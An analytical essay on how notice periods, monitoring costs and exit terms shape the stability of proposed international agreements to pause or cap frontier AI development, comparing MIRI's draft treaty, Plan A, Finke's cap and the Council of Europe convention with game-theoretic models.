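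A state that thinks itself as likely to leave as its rival would therefore prefer three months' notice. It would prefer twelve only if its rival were at least 1.7 times as likely to leave. This preference depends on how bad it is to be overtaken. If the loss were 100, the longer notice would save 41, almost as much as it takes away. A government should want long notice if it mainly fears others having frontier AI, and short notice if it mainly hopes to develop it first.

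A long notice period protects a state only if its rival gives notice. Under a twelve-month clause, the fast state in the example could gain 57 by breaking out in secret. Each side therefore needs to know whether it would discover a secret breakout in time.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

The economist Li Gan examines this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause frontier development for 36 months, and then the follower secretly resumes. It advances through its own research, at a speed of a, and through diffusion from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G when the follower resumes, it catches up after

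T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start. If δ is 13.3 per cent a month and u is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Diffusion fades as the gap shrinks, so the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own slower research. A follower that had kept pace without any diffusion would catch up in six months.

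The formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. In the full simulation, installed compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a later breakout starts with more chips. The catch-up time falls from 12 months for a breakout at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, although neither side's models have improved.

The catch-up time sets the response window, the time the leader has to discover the breakout and restart. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a secret programme would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

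### What members will pay for monitoring

Gan then asks whether both governments would accept the monitoring needed to deter a breakout. A government's payoff is 3.2 for a breakout that the other side fails to answer in time, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for staying paused while the rival advances. These payoffs combine assumed values for survival and strategic control with assumed costs and risks. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whether or not the other does, so they race.

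If the leader discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its programme, and the follower gets only the payoff of 1.0 from a race. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to lower the expected payoff of a breakout to 2.5, the same as for restraint. A government that broke out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so this level of monitoring is adequate only against governments that weigh the odds as the model assumes.

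Discoveries arrive randomly at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − exp(−mw). A 32 per cent chance requires mw to be 0.383. Monitoring lowers each government's payoff by 27m. Since restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, discoveries a month. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to this critical window at month 18.9 of the pause.

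| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff from restraint after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Halving the cost of monitoring moves the last date at which cooperation is supportable from month 18.9 to month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader's scheduled restart. If the cost doubles, the agreement can't begin. At the original monitoring cost, the last supportable date falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart after discovering a breakout, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

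The two countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's illustration, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent. The payoff from restraint is then 2.6, a breakout is less tempting, and cooperation can be sustained through month 25.5.

### How firm are these dates?

The finding that growing compute shortens the response window is much firmer than the specific date, month 18.9. Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and the date changes a lot when the payoffs change.

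One test replaces the assumed risks with those from the paper's own simulation, which are 2.3 per cent for a completed pause and 80 per cent for a race. Racing would then be so dangerous that a leader that discovered a breakout would at first prefer to stay paused, and its threat to restart would not deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible after six months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The simulation's risks derive from a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover that the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered only as an example. If full-speed development carried a 25 per cent risk instead, restraint would be worth less, and cooperation would end almost as soon as it began.

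The model calculates how long the leader has to answer the follower, but assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer the leader. If growing compute shortened the follower's time too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, even if the leader could later retake the lead. Suppose the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months. The follower would pass the leader's frozen AI models, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only that milestone mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. The deadline therefore depends on a temporary lead being useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

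The follower is also weak by present standards. Its own research matches what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute could produce, whereas the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gave China about a fifth of American compute. Gan tests a follower that relies less on diffusion and whose own research matches about 18 per cent of the leader's compute. At the start of the pause, this follower would need 7.6 months to catch up, and cooperation ends at month 2.5. A follower with the leader's full compute would need only 4.4 months, so an agreement could begin only if monitoring were much cheaper.

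However, Gan's model lets the follower hide its entire national programme. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners of Plan A expect inspectors to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A project limited to the remaining 1.5 per cent would advance far more slowly than the follower in the model. The catch-up times may therefore apply better to an open exit than to a secret breakout, because a state that leaves openly can use all its data centres.

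### What else inspectors learn

Gan treats the resources used as the only drawback of monitoring. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this drawback small compared with the military secrets that inspectors may learn. In their model, a state has to be open enough for its rival to catch it cheating, but not so open that the rival would rather use what it learns to attack or outbuild it. If no level of openness meets both conditions, an agreement that relies on inspectors is impossible. Coe and Vaynman reach similar results when both sides can arm.

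Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived there, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this conflict between transparency and security.

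Governments have reached agreements when they could check compliance from outside or limit what inspectors saw. The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspectors because spies could see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a Soviet factory but would not reveal the design of the permitted ones.

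Satellites can see a large data centre under construction, as they can a battleship, but they can't see what its chips are calculating, so a cap on training runs needs closer monitoring than a cap on buildings. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents a narrow ban on superintelligence as promising, because such a project would stand out from ordinary AI work and states could keep military systems out of the inspected sites. It predicts that controls on AI in general will fail, since civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspections of military production sites as feasible within two to four years, but lists political will and privacy as probable obstacles.

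Inspections can also make it riskier for a state to leave. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can shut out inspectors and then arm openly, which brings immediate punishment but denies its rival the advantage of attacking while inspectors are still inside. In practice, the rival would remember much of what it had learned, so a state that had shown inspectors the layout and power supply of its data centres would be easier to attack during its notice period.

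### When the rival gives notice

Month 18.9 is a deadline for deterring secret breakouts. A lawful exit is different because the member gives notice, so the others learn its plans immediately, without inspectors. They still need time to respond, and the response has to harm the departing member. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The same is true of an announced exit.

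Gan's catch-up times make it possible to work out how much time notice provides. Suppose the follower gives notice in month d of the pause and may not resume development until its notice period, N, is over. It then overtakes the leader after a further T(d + N) months, the catch-up time at that date. If the treaty has only two members, it ends for both on the same day. The leader can stay ahead if the time it needs to decide and restart is less than

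N + T(d + N).

If the follower gives twelve months' notice at month 12, the leader has 12 + 5.74 = 17.7 months. Without notice, the leader would have 8.6 months. A year's notice therefore adds only about nine months, because compute keeps growing while both sides wait.

In a treaty with many members, one state's exit normally leaves the others bound, so the leader has to give its own notice and wait N months. Because both countries wait equally long, the two waits cancel out, and the leader stays ahead only if it gives notice within T(d + N) months of the follower's notice. In this example that is 5.7 months, less than the leader would have had with no notice period.

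| Rule, with notice given at month 12 | Time the leader has |
|---|---|
| No notice period | 8.6 months to restart |
| 12 months' notice, treaty ends for both on the same day | 17.7 months to restart |
| 12 months' notice, each member must give its own | 5.7 months to give notice |
| 12 months' notice, but the follower may resume development at once | None, as the follower overtakes it after 8.6 months |

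A long notice period can therefore harm the members it is meant to protect. Negotiators could prevent this with a clause that bars the departing state from resuming until its notice ends and releases all other members on the same day. The clause would also have to let those members prepare during the notice period. If the leader left, a follower would benefit less from such a clause, because it would restart from behind however much warning it had.

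Plan A provides for destroying new data centres if the deal collapses, which would slow the departing state down. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold kill switches for the other's new compute, or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada. If this worked, the follower would restart with roughly the compute it had at signing, and its catch-up time would return to about 12 months.

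### Leaving first

A state may also leave because it expects its rival to. With Gan's payoffs, and leaving aside the cost of monitoring, a state gains nothing by leaving first as long as each side has time to respond to the other. A state that leaves gets 1.0, the payoff from a race. A state that stays gets 2.5 if its rival also stays, and 1.0 if the rival leaves and it responds in time, so it never does worse by waiting.

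If a state has too little time to respond to its rival's withdrawal, leaving is better whatever the rival does. A state that leaves gets 3.2 if its rival stays and 1.0 if its rival also leaves, compared with 2.5 and 0.6 for staying. Since growing compute shortens the catch-up time, a government that still has time to respond might also leave, for fear that it won't have enough next year. If the treaty ends for both sides on the same day, each has at least the notice period to respond, however fast the other becomes, so there is less reason for this fear.

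*The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful because it assumes that racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even for the winner. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing (the printed table swaps these two figures, which contradicts the game described in the text). Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so a state will race only if it expects its rival to. With these payoffs, it should stay in the treaty if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will stay.

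The disagreement is largely about how dangerous it is to race alone. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent if one country advances. If the risk were above 34 per cent and everything else stayed the same, a country would gain less from a successful breakout than from mutual restraint, so it would no longer be tempted to cheat on a compliant partner. But each government would have to believe the higher figure and trust that the other believed it too.

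When a treaty has more than two members, one exit can set off others. Suppose a treaty has five members and one leaves for its own reasons. If the second would leave after one departure, the third after two, and so on, all five leave. But if the second would leave only after two departures, the other four stay. Two treaties with almost identical members could therefore end very differently.

The historical evidence that one treaty exit leads to another is suggestive at best. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe as abandoned before Russia suspended part of New START, but the sequence does not prove that one exit caused the next. Five countries near Russia gave notice within two months of each other in 2025 that they would leave the landmine ban,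 but they were all responding to the same threat, and each might have left without the others. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar naval limits became untenable after political changes led Germany and Japan to abandon them.

A country outside the agreement could also start a chain of withdrawals. Finke thinks one likely reason for members to claim that circumstances have fundamentally changed is that a non-member has a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than they do. Inspections among the members would not remove that reason to leave. Friedman makes a similar objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either state a reason to stay as technology, leaders and relative power change.

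Notice periods can slow a chain of withdrawals, and may even reverse it. If one member gives notice, the others can give theirs the same week to protect their positions, and under the Vienna Convention they can all revoke their notices before the exits take effect. The chain reverses only if the first state can be persuaded to stay and the others believe that it will.

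## What do draft AI agreements leave a departing member?

Governments have not yet negotiated a treaty to limit frontier AI, but researchers have drafted terms for several. Their exit terms range from letting a state leave after a few months and keep all its data centres to requiring it to hand over or disable nearly all its AI chips before it leaves.

### A convention with nothing to resume

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, which opened for signature in 2024, is the only binding treaty among the texts compared here. Article 35 lets a member leave at any time without giving reasons. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice arrived, so a notice that arrived on 10 January would take effect on 1 May.

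The convention obliges its members to keep AI consistent with human rights, but it does not limit chips, training or capability, and it does not cover national defence. Members do not give up any programme by joining, so they would have nothing to resume if they left. The short notice period is therefore weak evidence of what governments would accept in a treaty that stopped their AI work.

### A cap on training

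In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty built around a global cap on training compute. A member of such a treaty would keep its data centres, engineers and models, so what it gave up would depend mostly on the notice period. In the earlier example of a fast technology, the option to resume would be worth 52 out of 100 with the NPT's three months' notice and 10 with twelve months.

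Finke recommends four months for a similar cap, signed by China and the members of NATO. Signatories could leave only over extraordinary events, as under the NPT. Finke assumes that they could not switch off one another's chips, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be damage to a state's reputation.

Finke chose this notice period to protect members that need to leave, whereas notice periods usually protect the members that stay. It is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. Members have to be free of the cap before that country can overtake them. The fastest build so far took about four months, so members should not have to wait longer than that.

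This leaves little slack. If a member took one month to discover the building work and another to decide what to do, the outsider could start training two months before the member was free. The member would probably still have far more chips, and Finke notes that a gigawatt site would take at least a year to build. If every member were alarmed, they could also agree to raise the cap immediately, so the withdrawal clause matters most when only one member is alarmed.

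A four-month notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data. It is still a month longer than the NPT requires. Finke warns that four months would be too long if data centres could be built faster.

The agreement would also end after five years unless its members renewed it. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, such as proof that developers could prevent catastrophic misuse. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A large member could therefore leave after five years by refusing to extend the agreement, without citing any extraordinary event.

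Finke accepts that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could use its last years to prepare for faster development. A cap on training runs would not stop them from buying chips or building data centres. Companies that had prepared this way would need almost no time to resume development when the agreement ended.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed exits from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The naval treaty is a poor example because it had an exit clause, which Japan used. Its success is better evidence for a fixed first term followed by a long notice period.

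A member with no exit clause could still wait for the five years to run out. In the worked example, however, a fast state that needed its programme more than about 26 months before the end would not find waiting worthwhile, even with no exit cost. Breaking out would be worth 67 to that state before any penalty. Finke concedes that violations are more likely when an agreement leaves its members too little sovereignty.

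### Handing over the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would go into a monitored facility.

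The withdrawal article copies the NPT's test of extraordinary events and supreme interests but does not require the departing state to say what the events were. The state must give twelve months' notice and, during that period, help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either transfer its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to approved holders outside its territory or permanently disable them.

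Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go further than any they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. A state that leaves the NPT can usually keep its power stations, but one that left this agreement would lose the machines that run its ordinary AI services as well as those that could train a forbidden model. It would keep its software, its engineers and what they had learned.

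The handover would also deter most governments from giving notice as a precaution. A state that had disabled its chips in the third month could still revoke its notice in the sixth and remain a member, but it would not get the chips back.

However, the draft sets no timetable within the twelve months. A state could delay the handover and break out in the eleventh month with everything intact. North Korea similarly kept its reactor and spent fuel because the Agreed Framework put dismantling at the end. A schedule that removed the largest clusters in the first weeks would close this gap.

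A state that left could still be attacked. Under the draft's article on "Protective Actions", a member with credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage that state's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Such measures must be necessary and proportionate, and in most cases follow milder ones such as sanctions. The article applies equally to members, former members and states that never joined.

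The legal basis for an attack is doubtful because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and lawyers disagree about whether that right covers a threat that is still developing. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but that promise would no longer bind a state that had left. The clause might therefore deter a small country much more than a nuclear power.

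A departing superpower could also obstruct its own exit procedure. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement's Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by unanimous consent. If either gave notice, it would presumably keep its vote during the twelve-month notice period and could block any plan for taking custody of its chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this with a council of fifteen that decides most matters by majority.

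Another article lets the Council cap yearly chip production so that no state can stockpile enough chips to resume quickly after withdrawing. Transfers of chipmaking equipment between members get stricter scrutiny than chip sales, because chips last only a few years, but a state that joined, acquired factories and then left could make new chips for a long time.

In the formula, a fast state that obeyed the exit terms would wait twelve months and then need at least three years to replace its chips and factories. After four years, a programme worth 100 would be worth less than 2 to that state, so the option to resume has no value. The same holds for any hazard μ above about 0.3 a year.

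A state that ignored the terms would do better than one that withdrew lawfully. MIRI's draft lets members keep using monitored chips for approved work, so a state that expelled the inspectors could use those chips for a forbidden training run within about a month. That would be worth 67 before penalties. Since lawful exit is worth nothing, the threat of Protective Actions has to reduce the value of breaking out by at least 67. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving the chips in place might make breakout too fast, and estimate that scrapping both the chips and their supply chain could make it take a decade or more. They kept the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and rely on monitoring and enforcement to prevent a breakout.

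### Licences and foreign sites

Scher and colleagues also mention ways to stop a state from resuming even if it refuses to cooperate. One is a hardware licence. Manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip, and the chip would run only while several governments kept approving it. If a state left or broke out of the agreement, the others would stop renewing its licences. The United States and China could also install kill switches in each other's clusters.

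A licence reduces the value of breaking out because the chips become useless wherever they are. If a fast state needed eleven months to buy replacements, its option would be worth 13 instead of 67. If nobody would sell to it and it had to build its own chip factories, the option would be worth nothing.

A chip with a monthly licence could run for up to a month after the other governments decided to cut it off. Late in a long pause, that might be enough time for a dangerous amount of progress. A daily licence would reduce the delay to a day at most, but it could shut down a country's AI services whenever a renewal message failed to arrive.

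No existing chip has a remote lock that governments could rely on. Scher and colleagues warn that current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and the same problem would affect a remote lock. Chips made before the agreement would run without a lock until engineers fitted one or the chips wore out.

Another idea is to put data centres in third countries, where other states could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew. The owner would then need at least a year to build a gigawatt site at home, which would reduce the fast state's option to 10. If construction took 3.6 years, as at the slowest sites Epoch AI tracks, the option would fall to zero.

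Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint slowdown, would use both methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that politicians might distrust a technical lock, but it is hard to fake troops seizing a building. Chinese missile strikes on data centres outside Washington might start a world war. If China instead sent troops to American data centres in Mongolia, the operators would probably wreck their own chips first and few people would die.

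This arrangement would give host countries power, since they could destroy the data centres too. Kokotajlo expects some hosts to welcome it and ask for money or a share of the computing power in return. Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites, although they have their own interests and would bargain over them. The arrangement also gets harder as more countries catch up. Davidson, writing for Forethought, points out that if Europe had some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, neither power alone could stop Europe, and each would have to trust the other to act.

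### When Plan A breaks down

Plan A sets no notice period and relies instead on destroying the compute built since the deal began. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Chips from before the deal would survive in what Forethought calls cold storage, and a departing state would have these left to resume with. If workers could reinstall them in about five months, the usual time to fit out a data centre, a fast state's option would be worth 40. Getting the programme back to its former size would take years.

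China would lose more than the United States. Forethought's plan for 2040 gives the United States 35 per cent of world compute and China 20 per cent, but their shares of the compute in cold storage are 80 and 8 per cent. Destroying the new data centres would raise the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1, although China would keep the algorithms that companies had published in the meantime. An American threat to withdraw would therefore be more convincing than a Chinese one.

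Losing the new data centres would also be an exit cost, one that would grow if, as Kokotajlo expects, more and more of the economy comes to depend on them. The exit cost in the worked example is 15. If the total reached 55, the option to resume from cold storage would be worthless.

All this depends on governments destroying the data centres. Kokotajlo wants that to be expensive, so that no government would do it over a tariff but all would do it to stop something worse. Asked whether the economic damage might deter governments, Kokotajlo accepted the concern and gave an example. A new American president might let companies race ahead with a plausible but unproven safety case, and other governments might not dare to destroy the data centres. The United States would then go ahead with all its compute, and its option would be worth at least 67. Kokotajlo argues that the world would still be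 better off than without a deal, because it would have had several years to prepare.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies before a human checked it.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies a different gap in Plan A, which explains in detail how each country could wreck the other's compute but has almost no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, American regulators consider it dangerous, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China gives way. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce outcomes that raw power would not.

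One of Plan A's authors replied to the critic that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author added that transparency and the ability to destroy compute would together be an improvement even if governments handled each dispute as it arose.

The critic's argument about exit is stronger. If nobody has agreed what counts as a breach, a government cannot tell which decisions might lead a rival to destroy its data centres, and the rival cannot tell when doing so would be justified. MIRI's draft does have a procedure, under which an accused member must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the Council may order an inspection. But as long as the United States and China are the Council's only members, a dispute between them could end in the same deadlock.

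### The terms compared

The table uses the earlier values for a fast technology, including an exit cost of 15 and a hazard of 1. The surrendered share is how much a state that leaves under the given terms has lost by the day it needs the programme.

| Agreement | Notice | May work continue during notice? | What is left to resume | Main exit cost | Share surrendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 3 to 4 months | Yes | Everything, as nothing was renounced | Reputation | None |
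| Miotti and Wasil's kind of cap, if it had the NPT's notice | 3 months | Preparation only | Data centres, staff, models | Reputation, possible sanctions | 48% |
| Finke | 4 months | Preparation only | Data centres, staff, models | Reputation | 55% |
| Plan A, new compute survives | None set | Not applicable | All compute | Diplomatic pressure | 33% |
| Plan A, new compute destroyed | None set | Not applicable | Stored chips from before the deal | Loss of new data centres | 60% or more |
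| MIRI draft | 12 months | No, and the state must give up or disable its chips | Staff and software | Loss of ordinary AI services, risk of attack | 100% |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. With a hazard of 0.4, Finke's terms would remove 39 per cent of the value instead of 55, and with a hazard of 1.7 they would remove 69 per cent. MIRI's would remove all of it in both cases. Using the same exit cost throughout also makes Plan A and the MIRI draft look more generous to a departing state than they are, because under either one it would lose much more than its reputation.

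The earlier formula also gives the smallest single payment that would make signing worthwhile. This payment depends heavily on how soon the state expects to need the programme. The table compares a government that expects to need it once in twenty years with one that expects to need it once in two years.

| Agreement | Payment if the need arises once in 20 years | Payment if it arises once in 2 years |
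|---|---|---|
| Plan A, new compute survives | 7 | 29 |
| Cap with 3 months' notice | 14 | 42 |
| Finke's 4 months, no fixed term | 17 | 48 |
| Finke's 4 months, ending after 5 years | 6 | 46 |
| Plan A, new compute destroyed | 20 | 53 |
| MIRI draft | 40 | 89 |

Finke's five-year term cuts the patient government's loss from signing by almost two-thirds, provided the agreement does end and the state can then restart its programme within a month. It reduces the loss very little for the impatient government, which expects to need its programme before the five years are up. A government already leading in AI probably resembles the impatient one.

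The main material incentive to join in MIRI's draft is access to chips. Members may buy AI chips and run approved systems on them, while outsiders risk a hostile response if they do either. Members also have a reason to stay, because they lose this access if they leave. The incentive should work well on countries that import their chips. It offers little to the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, and it might appeal to China mainly as a way around American export controls.

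MIRI relies far more on the danger it expects an agreement to remove. Suppose a government believed that a race had a 10 per cent chance of destroying its country, and that the agreement would eliminate that risk. It would sign without any other inducement if it valued survival about nine times as much as its programme. If it put the risk at 1 per cent, it would have to value survival about ninety times as much. Many governments would sign even then if they trusted the estimate and believed that the agreement would work.

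### Would a major power sign?

A government that agreed with MIRI that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone would see the exit terms differently, because it would place no value on the freedom to build it. By giving up the means to do so, it would lose only the ordinary uses of its chips. Scher and colleagues think leaders who understood the risk would act. MIRI adds that states often appear to lack the will for a policy until a crisis or a shift in public opinion suddenly changes that.

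A country that expected to lose the race would have a further reason to sign. Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would suit China, which is behind. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is less likely to want a deal, because its lead encourages it to continue. But *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China sees itself as losing. China trails in AI models but leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else.

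The same critic also objects more generally to exposing one's data centres to a rival. A country would certainly be vulnerable from the day it signed, while the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain. A rival that depended less on AI might destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage, and an unstable leader might do it for no good reason. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts who disagree with one another to tell them that an AI project had become dangerous.

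History partly supports the sceptics. NPT members could not agree on a common rule that a departing state must return its nuclear imports, a much milder demand than surrendering all large chip clusters. The two superpowers did destroy their missiles under the INF Treaty, but they kept similar ones that it did not cover and were free to build new ones after leaving.

MIRI's terms would also leave a departing member worse off than a state that had never joined. The member would have to give up its chips before leaving, while a state that never joined would keep its chips unless someone seized them, though it might face sanctions or an attack. A cautious government might therefore prefer to follow the same limits voluntarily without joining, unless the members made staying out just as dangerous.

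The drafters themselves have doubts about their proposals. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal but that these are hard to create in practice, and they cite North Korea, which sanctions did not stop. In the notes to the book's version, the drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

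Major powers seem unlikely to accept MIRI's withdrawal article while their leaders still see frontier AI mainly as a source of strength, though they might accept parts of it sooner. Scher and colleagues themselves outline a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and chip tracking, with binding limits later. A cap on chip production could come before any duty to hand chips over. A state that left would keep its chips, but the cap would have stopped its means of resuming from growing while it was a member.
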